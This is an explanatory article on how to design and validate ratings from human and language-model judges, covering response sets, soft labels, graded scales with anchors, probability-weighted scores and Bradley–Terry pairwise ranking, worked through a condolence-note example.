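Guerdan and colleagues describe the connection between the two formats with a model. For a yes/no question with no careless errors, it reduces to:

share voting "appropriate" = a + s × b

Here a is the share of raters who think only "appropriate" is reasonable, b is the share who think both answers are, and s is the chance that someone who accepts both will pick "appropriate". On the divided panel this gives 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, and on the undecided panel it gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A panel on which all 100 people accept both answers and pick "appropriate" 60% of the time would also give 0.6. So when a panel votes 60 to 40, anywhere from 40% to 100% of its members may find "inappropriate" reasonable.

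The full model, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* sets out, adds a step for carelessness:

votes = F × E × θ

θ lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they read carefully. E contains the chances that a rater slips and reports a different set. F contains the chances of picking each option from a given set. The researchers prove that even with no slips, the votes determine θ only if every permitted response set contains a single option. More raters don't solve the problem, since they only measure the 60-to-40 split more precisely.

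To work backwards, an evaluator needs one more number, which the researchers call the sensitivity parameter, β. For note B, it is the chance that someone who voted "appropriate" also considers "inappropriate" reasonable. Everyone who voted "inappropriate" presumably considers it reasonable too, so:

share finding "inappropriate" reasonable = 0.40 + β × 0.60

On the divided panel, β is 0 and the share is 40%. On the undecided panel, 40 of the 60 people who voted "appropriate" accept both answers, so β is two-thirds and the share is 80%.

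The model assumes that raters with the same response set have the same chance of picking each option. That may be wrong for social judgements, because a cautious rater may reject the note whenever in doubt, while a relaxed one passes it. The paper acknowledges that real raters may not be so uniform.

### Choosing the wrong judge

The choice of format also affects which language model an evaluator trusts. Suppose the undecided panel represents people's views, and an evaluator runs two model judges on note B many times. Judge M marks only "appropriate" as reasonable on 60% of runs and only "inappropriate" on 40%, so its votes match the panel's exactly. Judge N has the same response sets as the panel, but it picks "inappropriate" whenever it marks both answers as reasonable, so it votes "appropriate" on 20% of runs.

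An evaluator comparing votes would choose M. But M would estimate that 40% of people find "inappropriate" reasonable, when the true figure is 80%. N would correctly estimate 80%, and it seems worse only because it breaks ties differently from people.

The first version of the study looked for this effect in Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Five language models rated the comments in both formats. The estimated β, here the chance that a model would also accept "toxic" after voting "not toxic", ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for people's β and calculated what the human response sets would have been for each.

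They then measured how often each model would make the same decision as people about which comments to suppress. When people's β was 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and it also agreed most often with the majority human vote. When β was 0.3, Mistral Small matched people's decisions most often, but Sonnet still did best on the usual comparison with majority votes. Choosing Sonnet would have reduced agreement on decisions by 34.5%.

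A small increase in β, from 0 to 0.05, also doubled the estimated share of toxic comments when the threshold was one half. The size of this effect depends on how many comments lie just below the threshold. In an expanded version, the researchers deliberately sampled contested Civil Comments items, with an agreement level between 20% and 50%, so the estimate might change less for an ordinary batch.

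In the published study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual forced-choice methods could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In an illustration in the study's code repository, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice.

The expanded preprint, which used eight of these commercial systems, shows how the error can arise on a task closer to style. One forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet for judging the fluency of news summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The models' β values for this task ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

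The 31% figure is a maximum, and it depends on simulated human response sets. The researchers varied people's β over the range they had observed in models, without showing that people fall in that range. Many of the judge models are also old. The result is good evidence that forced choice can mislead an evaluator by a wide margin, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Adding "maybe", or asking for every reasonable answer

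The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "maybe", and tell raters to choose it whenever both "appropriate" and "inappropriate" seem reasonable. The divided panel would then vote 60 appropriate, 0 maybe and 40 inappropriate, while the undecided panel would vote 20 appropriate, 80 maybe and 0 inappropriate. In a simulation with 100 items and 50 judges, one rating per item on a task with a complete set of options worked as well as three ratings per item on a task without one.

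The instruction has to define "maybe" carefully. DICES lets raters answer "unsure", but a rater can be unsure because the conversation is confusing or the topic is unfamiliar. Another rater might understand note B and think reasonable people could disagree about the verdict. If both have to choose the same option, the evaluator can't tell whether a rater lacked understanding or thought more than one verdict was defensible.

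For questions with more options, the researchers recommend collecting response sets directly. Existing forced-choice data can still be used. According to lguerdan, about 100 ratings in which people give both a forced choice and a response set are enough to estimate F and reconstruct the remaining response sets reasonably well. If those ratings can't be collected, the repository's fallback is to compare the full distributions of human and model votes, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, instead of comparing majority labels.

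Response sets become unwieldy on longer scales. A 1–5 scale has 31 possible sets, and SummEval has only eight human ratings per summary, so the researchers collapsed its scale to pass/fail, counting 4 and 5 as a pass. Their response-set results therefore show the benefit of recording doubt about a binary verdict, but provide little evidence about recording it on a finer scale.

Raters might also tick both answers to avoid thinking. Forcing them to pick one would hide their uncertainty without removing it, as argued in the repository. But if nearly everyone ticks both answers for notes A, B and C, the evaluator learns that the question is too vague to distinguish the notes and still can't say which is best.

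### When a vote share measures degree

The share of raters who pass a note measures how well it fits when the raters have roughly the same norms and differ only by random error. A panel's pass rate then rises with the latent score, just as one judge's does over repeated readings, so an evaluator can infer the score from the votes. The method works poorly at the extremes, because a panel of 100 would probably reject both note D and any worse note unanimously.

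If the judges hold opposing norms, the same arithmetic gives a meaningless answer. On the divided panel, a 60% pass rate would translate into a latent score slightly above the cutpoint, but nobody on that panel thinks the note is borderline. A warmer draft might further please the 60% who passed the note and further offend the 40% who failed it, without changing the vote share.

Asking each rater to judge the same note again can help separate these cases. The table shows how often raters would repeat their vote, assuming they don't remember it.

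| Explanation for a 60-to-40 vote | Raters who repeat their vote |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same impression, with random error | 52% |
| Undecided panel | 60% |
| Divided panel | 100% |

The divided panel stands out. Random error and indecision differ by only 8 percentage points, too little to tell them apart reliably with 100 raters, so the evaluator would still need to ask for response sets.

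Vote shares can also train models. A *soft label* records the distribution of votes, such as 0.6 appropriate and 0.4 inappropriate, where a gold label would record only "appropriate". A standard training method penalises a model according to the probability, q, that it assigns to "appropriate":

penalty = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q is 0.6. With the gold label, the 0.4 term disappears and the penalty keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training rewards the model for being certain about a note that divides people. Soft labels avoid this, but they still can't distinguish the divided panel from the undecided one, because they come from forced choices.

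Vote shares from language models need more caution. Running one model 100 times measures how much that model's answers vary, which may not resemble how much people's answers vary. Instead of repeating runs, an evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of errors that model judges share, verdicts based on these probabilities matched the models' written verdicts 96.96% of the time. That supports using the probabilities to find a model's preferred answer, but not treating a probability of 0.6 as a forecast that 60% of people will agree.

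Combining several models helps less if they make the same mistakes. If ten judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as averaging the votes of 1.8 independent judges would. Running a single model with different settings may add little variety. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the choice of model caused most of the variation between judges, while the amount of reasoning a model did affected neither its accuracy nor its leniency.

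### Datasets that keep individual ratings

DICES is one of the larger attempts to preserve disagreement about a social judgement. Its conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. Experts classed more than 40% of the 350 conversations as benign and divided the rest evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme harm. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations.

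After the removals, Aroyo and colleagues had judgements from 104 people on every conversation, or 36,400 sets of ratings. Most projects collect three to five sets per conversation. A second DICES collection has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. Both collections include the raters' demographic details, so a researcher can check whether disagreements follow age, gender or ethnicity.

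Such checks still require choosing a statistic, and the choice can change which group appears to agree most. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did when agreement was measured by inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed the most when it was measured by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer. A single gold label per conversation would have hidden both patterns.

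Several groups have used individual ratings to predict how people's judgements will differ. Aroyo and colleagues describe a system by Davani and colleagues that models each rater separately but shares most of what it learns across raters, which improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Röttger and colleagues describe *jury learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, which predicts how a group with a specified demographic make-up would judge a piece of content. An evaluator could use a similar system to predict, for example, how older managers would react to note B. But the system would need enough ratings from older managers, and demographics are only a rough proxy for the experiences that shape someone's norms.

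### Whether a clear standard would settle it

Many organisations want a single standard rather than a survey of opinion. A company that sends condolence notes on behalf of its staff could decide that notes from new employees must address managers by surname, write the rule down and train judges to apply it. Any remaining disagreement would then come from a judge's mistake or a gap in the rule.

Röttger and colleagues call this *prescriptive* annotation and contrast it with *descriptive* annotation, which encourages raters to give their own views. They tested both by dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asking each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

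| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so a clear standard can produce agreement even on a divisive subject. A short definition didn't reduce disagreement, and the annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving personal opinions. A one-line criterion such as "appropriate to this relationship" is therefore likely to collect personal opinions, whatever the evaluator intended.

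Written guidelines also let people read and challenge the standard. When raters give their own views, an evaluator can't easily tell an unusual belief from a mistake, and low agreement may mean only that the subject is divisive.

But agreement under guidelines shows that the raters applied the rule, not that the rule predicts how anyone will react. Helen Marsh hasn't read the company's guidelines, and if 40% of managers would find being addressed by surname cold, they will still find it cold after the judges have learned to require it. Someone also has to choose the rule, and may choose badly if nobody from the affected groups takes part. Guidelines also can't cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

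The two approaches serve different purposes, and the evaluator has to choose one for each criterion before collecting ratings. For condolence notes, it would make sense to use both. A written rule can settle whether a note may include a work request, and a rule against such requests would fail note D. Whether note B is too familiar depends on how people receive it, so the evaluator should ask for personal reactions and keep them all.

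### How many raters, and which ones

Recording the spread of judgements takes a lot of resources. For a note that 60% of a panel passes, the table shows the 95% confidence interval for the share of the relevant population that would pass it, assuming the panel is a random sample of that population.

| Raters | Passes | Plausible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
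| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |

The panel of ten can't establish whether most people would accept note B. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per item. Judging 200 notes with 100 raters each would take 20,000 judgements, or about 333 hours at a minute per judgement, compared with about 17 hours for five raters each.

An evaluator could save money by having five raters judge every note and sending only the notes they disagree on to a larger panel. This would catch most of the heavily contested notes, since five raters would all agree on a note that splits opinion 60 to 40 only about 9% of the time. But they would all agree on a 90-to-10 note about 59% of the time, so the method would often miss an objection held by a small minority.

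The evaluator also has to decide whose judgements to collect. Suppose 90% of people in informal workplaces accept note B, but only 30% of people in formal ones do. A panel drawn equally from both would pass it by 60 to 40. A panel with 80% from informal workplaces would pass it by 78 to 22, and one with 80% from formal workplaces would reject it by 58 to 42.

Aroyo and colleagues addressed this by recruiting for balance across 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. But their panel for the 350 conversations came entirely from the United States, and a demographically balanced panel isn't necessarily balanced on the norms that matter for a particular item. For note B, managers in workplaces like Marsh's would probably be more informative than a cross-section of the public. Managers who have lost a parent would probably be more informative still, but a hundred of them would be hard to recruit.

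## Graded scales: how many points, what they mean and how consistently they are used

Asking a hundred people about note B is expensive. With a graded scale, each judge rates how well the note fits using three or more ordered grades, so even one rating gives some information about degree. But it is hard to know what a grade means. One judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a language model may give a 4 to nearly everything.

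### From an impression to a grade

On a five-point scale, four cutpoints divide the latent line, and the judge reports the grade for the stretch where its impression falls. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which analyses human and model ratings of summaries, describes this with the many-facet Rasch model, a formula long used in educational testing:

log(chance of grade c + 1 / chance of grade c) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold c

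Each response has a quality, each judge a severity and each criterion a difficulty. Each step between neighbouring grades has a threshold. Suppose note B has quality 0.5, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the four thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 1. The table shows the grades that a lenient judge (severity 0) and a strict judge (severity 1) would give note B.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
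| Lenient | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% |
| Strict | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% |

For the same note, the lenient judge is most likely to give a 4 and the strict judge a 3. If several judges grade the same notes, an evaluator can estimate how severe each judge is and adjust for it. To detect a shift shared by every judge, the evaluator still needs fixed reference notes.

The thresholds also show whether a judge really uses every grade. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate-speech ratings, checks that the thresholds rise in order. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, no level of quality makes 3 the most likely grade, and the middle of the scale isn't working as intended.

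### What described anchors do

A bare instruction to "rate from 1 to 5" leaves each judge to choose its own cutpoints. Anchors tell the judge where to put them, by describing each grade and, ideally, giving an example. Here is a scale for a new employee writing to a bereaved manager:

| Grade | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sincere and respectful, and no more familiar than two brief meetings allow. A tactful colleague would change nothing. | Note A |
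| 4 | Kind and suited to the occasion, but a phrase or two assumes slightly too much closeness. | Note B |
| 3 | Sympathetic but clearly awkward. The manager would notice, but probably wouldn't mind. | "Please be advised that I was sorry to learn of your father's death." |
| 2 | Contains something likely to make the manager uncomfortable, such as a joke or a work request. | Notes C and D |
| 1 | Likely to hurt, because it mocks the death or treats it as unimportant. | "Sorry about your dad, but these things happen. Back on Monday?" |

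These descriptions give the judge a question to answer at each boundary. To choose between 2 and 3, for example, it has to decide whether the note would make Marsh uncomfortable or only seem awkward to her. Labels such as "good" and "very good" would give it much less guidance.

Anchors are prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense. Listing note B as a 4 overrules the four panellists who rejected it, so an evaluator who wants to learn how people react to B should leave it out of the examples.

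Examples can affect more than the grade they illustrate. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses in an evaluation of a financial advice assistant. Some movement is expected, since anchoring examples are meant to move cutpoints, but grades from before and after the change aren't comparable. The paper identifies three other influences on scores: the order in which the prompt lists the grades, the labels it gives them, and the score it attaches to a reference answer.

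Adding more description to a rubric can lower agreement between models and people. Han and Kim cite research on essay scoring and instruction following in which more complex rubrics reduced agreement, while representative examples and added context tended to improve it.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the scale, so that 1 becomes the best grade and 5 the worst, to test whether a model is following the descriptions or just favouring certain numbers. A judge that gave note B a 4 should now give it a 2, which converts back to a 4. Because models' scores also vary between runs of the same prompt, the test compares the disagreement between the two directions with the disagreement between repeated runs in one direction.

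### Unused grades and generous defaults

A judge given a 100-point scale may use only some of its points. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. Across 64,000 ratings, they almost never gave scores from 1 to 60, and they gave scores such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92. In other tasks, scores cluster near the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies this tendency in clinical scoring, where mistakes at the extremes of the scale matter most.

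Scores for ordinary chatbot answers crowd mostly near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models grade pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, with one preferred and one rejected answer in each pair. On a 1–10 scale, the preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute this to most answers looking strong when graded alone. The same could easily happen with condolence notes, since even note D contains a polite and grammatical expression of sympathy.

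The models were also inconsistent. Each graded every answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even the most consistent models gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. When most answers score between 7 and 9, a change of one point can reverse the order of two answers.

Bunching also produces ties. The next table compares the models' grades with GPT-4's preferences and shows what happened when two of the models used ten grades instead of five.

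| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Both models had far fewer ties on the longer scale. For Llama, the share of pairs that agreed with GPT-4's order rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share that contradicted it rose by 4.3, so the extra grades carried some information. For InternLM, the two shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, which is no better than breaking the ties at random. Because the comparison uses GPT-4's order as the reference, it doesn't show how well either model matches people.

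### Private standards and unequal steps

Two judges can use the same five-point scale differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* gives the example of one judge that uses every grade from 1 to 5 and another that uses only 3, 4 and 5. A 3 is an average grade from the first judge but the lowest grade the second gives. The study therefore compares the judges' estimated latent scores rather than their raw grades.

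An evaluator can correct a judge's private standard by rescaling its grades, but only if the judge responds to the same quality as people do. For the coherence of summaries, all seven models in the study gave higher latent scores to summaries that people had graded higher, though the models spaced the scores differently. On one measure of image quality, the models' latent scores levelled off or fell as the human grades rose. Rescaling might help with the summaries, but it wouldn't help with the images, where the models seem to have been judging something else. Rescaling also can't separate two notes that received the same grade.

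Another problem with averaging grades is that it assumes every step is the same size. Suppose one system's notes are half 2s and half 5s, while another's are half 3s and half 4s. Both average 3.5. On the condolence scale, though, the step from 3 to 2 is where a note starts to make the recipient uncomfortable, and a company may care about it much more than the step from 5 to 4. If the company values grades 1 to 5 at 0, 10, 60, 85 and 100 points, the first system averages 55 and the second 72.5.

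Someone who wanted only the best notes could choose values that favour the first system. The grades don't determine which values are right, so an evaluator should publish the share of notes at each grade alongside any average.

### Weighting grades by their probabilities

When a language model is about to produce a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Ordinary scoring keeps only one of them. *Probability-weighted scoring* multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results. If a judge gives note B a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.3:

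score = 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

Another note, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same grades, would score 3.9. The most likely grade for both is 4, so ordinary scoring would usually treat them as tied. If the model puts some probability on words that aren't grades, the evaluator must first rescale the grades' probabilities to add up to 1.

The average of many repeated grades would approach the weighted score, which can be computed without repeating the grading. The weighted score also stays the same for a given prompt, as long as the model's probabilities don't change.

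*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often a judge favoured the response that people preferred. Using the weighted average of the judge's possible answers beat using its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across four models, two datasets and several prompt formats. Much of the gain came from pairs where the most likely answers tied. When GPT-4o graded responses from 1 to 9, its most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs in one dataset, and the weighted averages picked the better response in 72% of those.

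Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before grading can remove this advantage. The explanation usually favors one view by the time the model gives its grade, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. In the same tests, explaining first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's weighted scores from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

Girrbach and colleagues also found gains from weighted scores, but not for every model. On ten sets of paired responses, using weighted scores instead of ordinary 1–10 grades raised Phi-4's average accuracy from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. When the models ranked answers from 22 systems, Qwen's ordinary grades had a correlation of 0.40 with a ranking by GPT-5 Mini, while its weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15. A small classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity reached 0.46, so the model contained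 information about quality that its grade probabilities did not reflect.

Weighted grades help mainly with ranking. When the researchers compared scores with reference ratings of single answers, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Selene-1 did about equally well with weighted and ordinary grades.

They also asked the models whether each answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B ranked pairs slightly better this way than with ordinary 1–10 grades, while Llama and Selene-1 did slightly worse. So a yes/no question can still give information about degree if the evaluator uses the probability of "yes" rather than just the verdict. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the probabilities matched the reference ratings of single answers less well than the 1–10 grades did.

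Weighting can't correct a judge's standards, so if the model overrates polished prose, the weighted score will also be too high. The calculation still treats the steps between grades as equal, and it hides the spread. A judge split evenly between 3 and 5 gives the same score, 4.0, as a judge certain of a 4.

### Changing the range of numbers

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three ranges. The students' sessions on different ranges were about a week or more apart, to make earlier scores harder to remember.

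The researchers averaged the human scores and the model scores for each item, then measured agreement between the two averages with an ICC that penalises constant differences. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average gap between people and models was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the range, compared with 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100.

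The results are more complicated when the benchmarks are considered separately. In this table, the "people" and "models" columns give the agreement within each panel on the 0–5 range, and the last three columns give the agreement between people and models.

| Benchmark | People | Models | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
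| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |

The 0–5 range did best on four benchmarks, the 0–100 range on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 range on MT-Bench. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so these rankings are uncertain. Treated as an ordinary correlation, the MT-Bench figure of 0.517 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.76.

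The model panel agreed far less on MT-Bench and SummEval than on similarity or toxicity. The human figures appear to describe the average of 12 raters and the model figures the average of six, which favors the humans because larger panels average out more error. But by the standard formula for adjusting for panel size, six people would still have reached about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, well above the models' 0.632 and 0.573.

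Subjectivity alone does not easily explain the low agreement, because both panels agreed closely on MoralChoice, whose items ask for moral judgements such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who may soon fight again. Agreement may have been higher there because the items vary more in quality, which tends to raise an ICC. On MT-Bench, the average gap between people and models was 8.5% of the 0–5 range, smaller than the 10.2% on sentence similarity, even though MT-Bench's ICC was much lower. Li and colleagues report both measures because they can diverge.

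Models also gave the same item different scores on different ranges, even after conversion to a common scale. Across the full benchmarks, each model's agreement with itself averaged 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. Some of this disagreement is probably random rather than an effect of the range, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary.

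Judges in the study could give fractional scores on every range, so a judge using 0–5 could answer 3.5 or 4.2. The study therefore tested the effect of changing the numbers at the ends of the scale, not of offering six grades rather than eleven. It also had no binary condition, so it provides no evidence on whether 0–5 works better than pass/fail. It provides little evidence about anchored scales, since most of the prompts listed things to consider without describing what each score meant.

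### Better instructions and longer scales

The item response theory study tested the instructions and the number of grades separately. Seven models judged chatbot conversations from the TopicalChat dataset, using a prompt and three trivial variations on it: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

The study measures *prompt consistency* and *marginal reliability*. Prompt consistency is how much the clustering of same-grade responses in latent quality varies in tightness across the four versions of the prompt, relative to the average tightness. Lower is better, and the researchers regard anything below 0.10 as acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share-of-variation figure discussed earlier, and higher is better.

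More detailed instructions mostly improved consistency. Averaged across the judges in the study's conference slides, the figure fell from 0.22 to 0.16, while reliability barely changed. Asking the models to reason before grading had mixed effects. When the instructions were already detailed, it improved Llama 4 Maverick's figure from 0.16 to 0.06 but worsened GPT-4o mini's from 0.15 to 0.33.

Changing the number of grades mainly affected reliability. On the three criteria that originally had three grades (naturalness, coherence and engagingness), average reliability was 0.80 with three grades and 0.93 with either five or seven. The slides start from about 0.71, which makes the gain look larger, but that figure includes two yes/no criteria that the five- and seven-grade results leave out. Going from five grades to seven also made five of the seven models more sensitive to trivial rewording.

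Because the four prompts were almost identical, any constant bias, such as overrating cheerful conversations, would appear in this measure as a real difference in quality. The result suggests that models can use five grades consistently, but not that the extra grades match differences people see.

### How many points to use

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, tested five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10, a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes/no. In repeated runs, most of the models were less consistent with the agree/disagree and yes/no scales than with the numeric ones. Their yes/no answers also agreed poorly with their own 1–10 scores.

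That comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the models are obsolete. Poor agreement between two formats also doesn't show which one is at fault. And a small change in a judge's impression can flip a yes to a no while moving a numeric score by only a point, so the statistic may penalise the binary scale more for the same inconsistency.

Many comparisons of scale length have a similar bias. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about what language models should remember, compared scales of five to ten points using three judges and 30 responses, and adopted five points. Exact agreement was 40% with five points and 13.3% with ten, but two judges choosing at random would agree 20% of the time on five points and 10% on ten. Variance adjusted for scale length differed much less, at 0.073 against 0.088.

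Longer scales do better on other measures. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's grades conflicted with its own choice between two responses. Moving from 5 points to 100 reduced the conflict rate from 29.7% to 24.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.0% to 24.0% for GPT-4o. They count equal grades as a conflict when the model prefers one of the responses, so a longer scale can lower the rate just by producing fewer ties.

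The number of grades matters less with probability weighting, because weighting can produce scores between grades. When Wang, Zhang and Choi expanded the scale from 9 points to 99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's weighted scores on one dataset fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at 79.3%.

A scale's range can matter as well as its number of grades. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the scores Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave to summaries were highly sensitive to the range in the prompt. An evaluator who changes from 1–5 to 0–4 should check the results again, even though both scales have five grades.

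A scale of five grades, each with a description, is a sensible starting point for judging condolence notes. In theory, five well-placed grades keep up to 92% of the information in a latent score, and the TopicalChat results suggest that current models benefit from having more than three. A rubric writer can also describe five levels of fit that a judge can tell apart, which would be much harder with ten. But the evidence doesn't show that five is best for every judge or task, and someone choosing between several good drafts may need finer distinctions.

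A small pilot can show whether a ten-point scale is more informative than a five-point one for a particular judge. The evaluator could have the judge grade the same notes several times on each scale, then find the pairs that tie on the five-point scale but not on the ten-point one. The extra grades are worth keeping if people usually order those pairs as the judge does. If people agree with the judge only about half the time, the longer scale is separating tied notes no better than chance.

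## Pairwise preferences: ranking responses by comparison

A pairwise preference records which of two responses meets a criterion better. Like a pass/fail verdict, it has only two possible results, but the judge compares the responses with each other rather than with a fixed cutoff. A strict judge is strict with both responses, so its strictness largely cancels out.

In the earlier condolence-note example, note A had a latent score of 0.9 and note B had 0.1, and the judge's impression of each note varied between readings with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a cutpoint of 0, separate verdicts give A and B the same mark 57% of the time, but a judge comparing them directly prefers A 87% of the time. Notes B and C are only 0.2 apart, and the judge prefers B just 61% of the time, so one comparison of two close notes is not much better than a guess. Over many comparisons, though, the win rate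 shows how far apart the notes are.

### From Thurstone to Bradley–Terry

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the method in 1927, according to the short history in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, a judge's impression of each item varies normally around a true value, and the judge prefers whichever item happens to seem better at that moment:

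P(i beats j) = Φ((θi − θj) / (σ√2))

Here θ is an item's true value and σ is the standard deviation of an impression. The √2 appears because both impressions vary. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most researchers now use, which has a very similar curve and simpler arithmetic:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, θ is an item's strength. Two items of equal strength each win half the time. If their strengths differ by 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the stronger item wins 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%, of comparisons. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

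The probabilities depend only on the gaps between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of them. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no pass mark. Its unit also depends on the judges. If careless judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and careful ones do so 90% of the time, the gap estimated from the careful judges is twice as large, even though the notes are the same.

### Ranking the four notes

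Suppose 120 people each compare two of the condolence notes, 20 for each of the six pairs. Each row of this invented table shows how many times a note won.

| Note | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 15 | 17 | 19 | 51 | 1.42 |
| B | 5 | – | 12 | 17 | 34 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 8 | – | 15 | 26 | −0.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | 9 | −1.42 |

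To find the strengths, a computer adjusts them until each note's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With the strengths above, A should beat B 76% of the time, C 84% and D 94%. Over 20 comparisons with each, that comes to about 51 wins, the number A actually got.

Every pair of notes was compared equally often here, so ranking the notes by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. If some notes had stronger opponents than others, the model would adjust for that. The historical-writing benchmark Chronologic also builds a scale from comparisons.

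The estimated strengths are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between B and C runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so even 120 comparisons are too few to show which is better. A note that won all its comparisons would have no finite strength, because a higher value would always fit the results better. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes how analysts avoid this by adding a small penalty that pulls extreme strengths towards the middle.

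### Comparative judgement in schools

Education researchers call this method comparative judgement and use it mainly to mark essays. A judge reads two essays, decides which is better overall, then moves on to another pair. Its advocates usually argue that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time.

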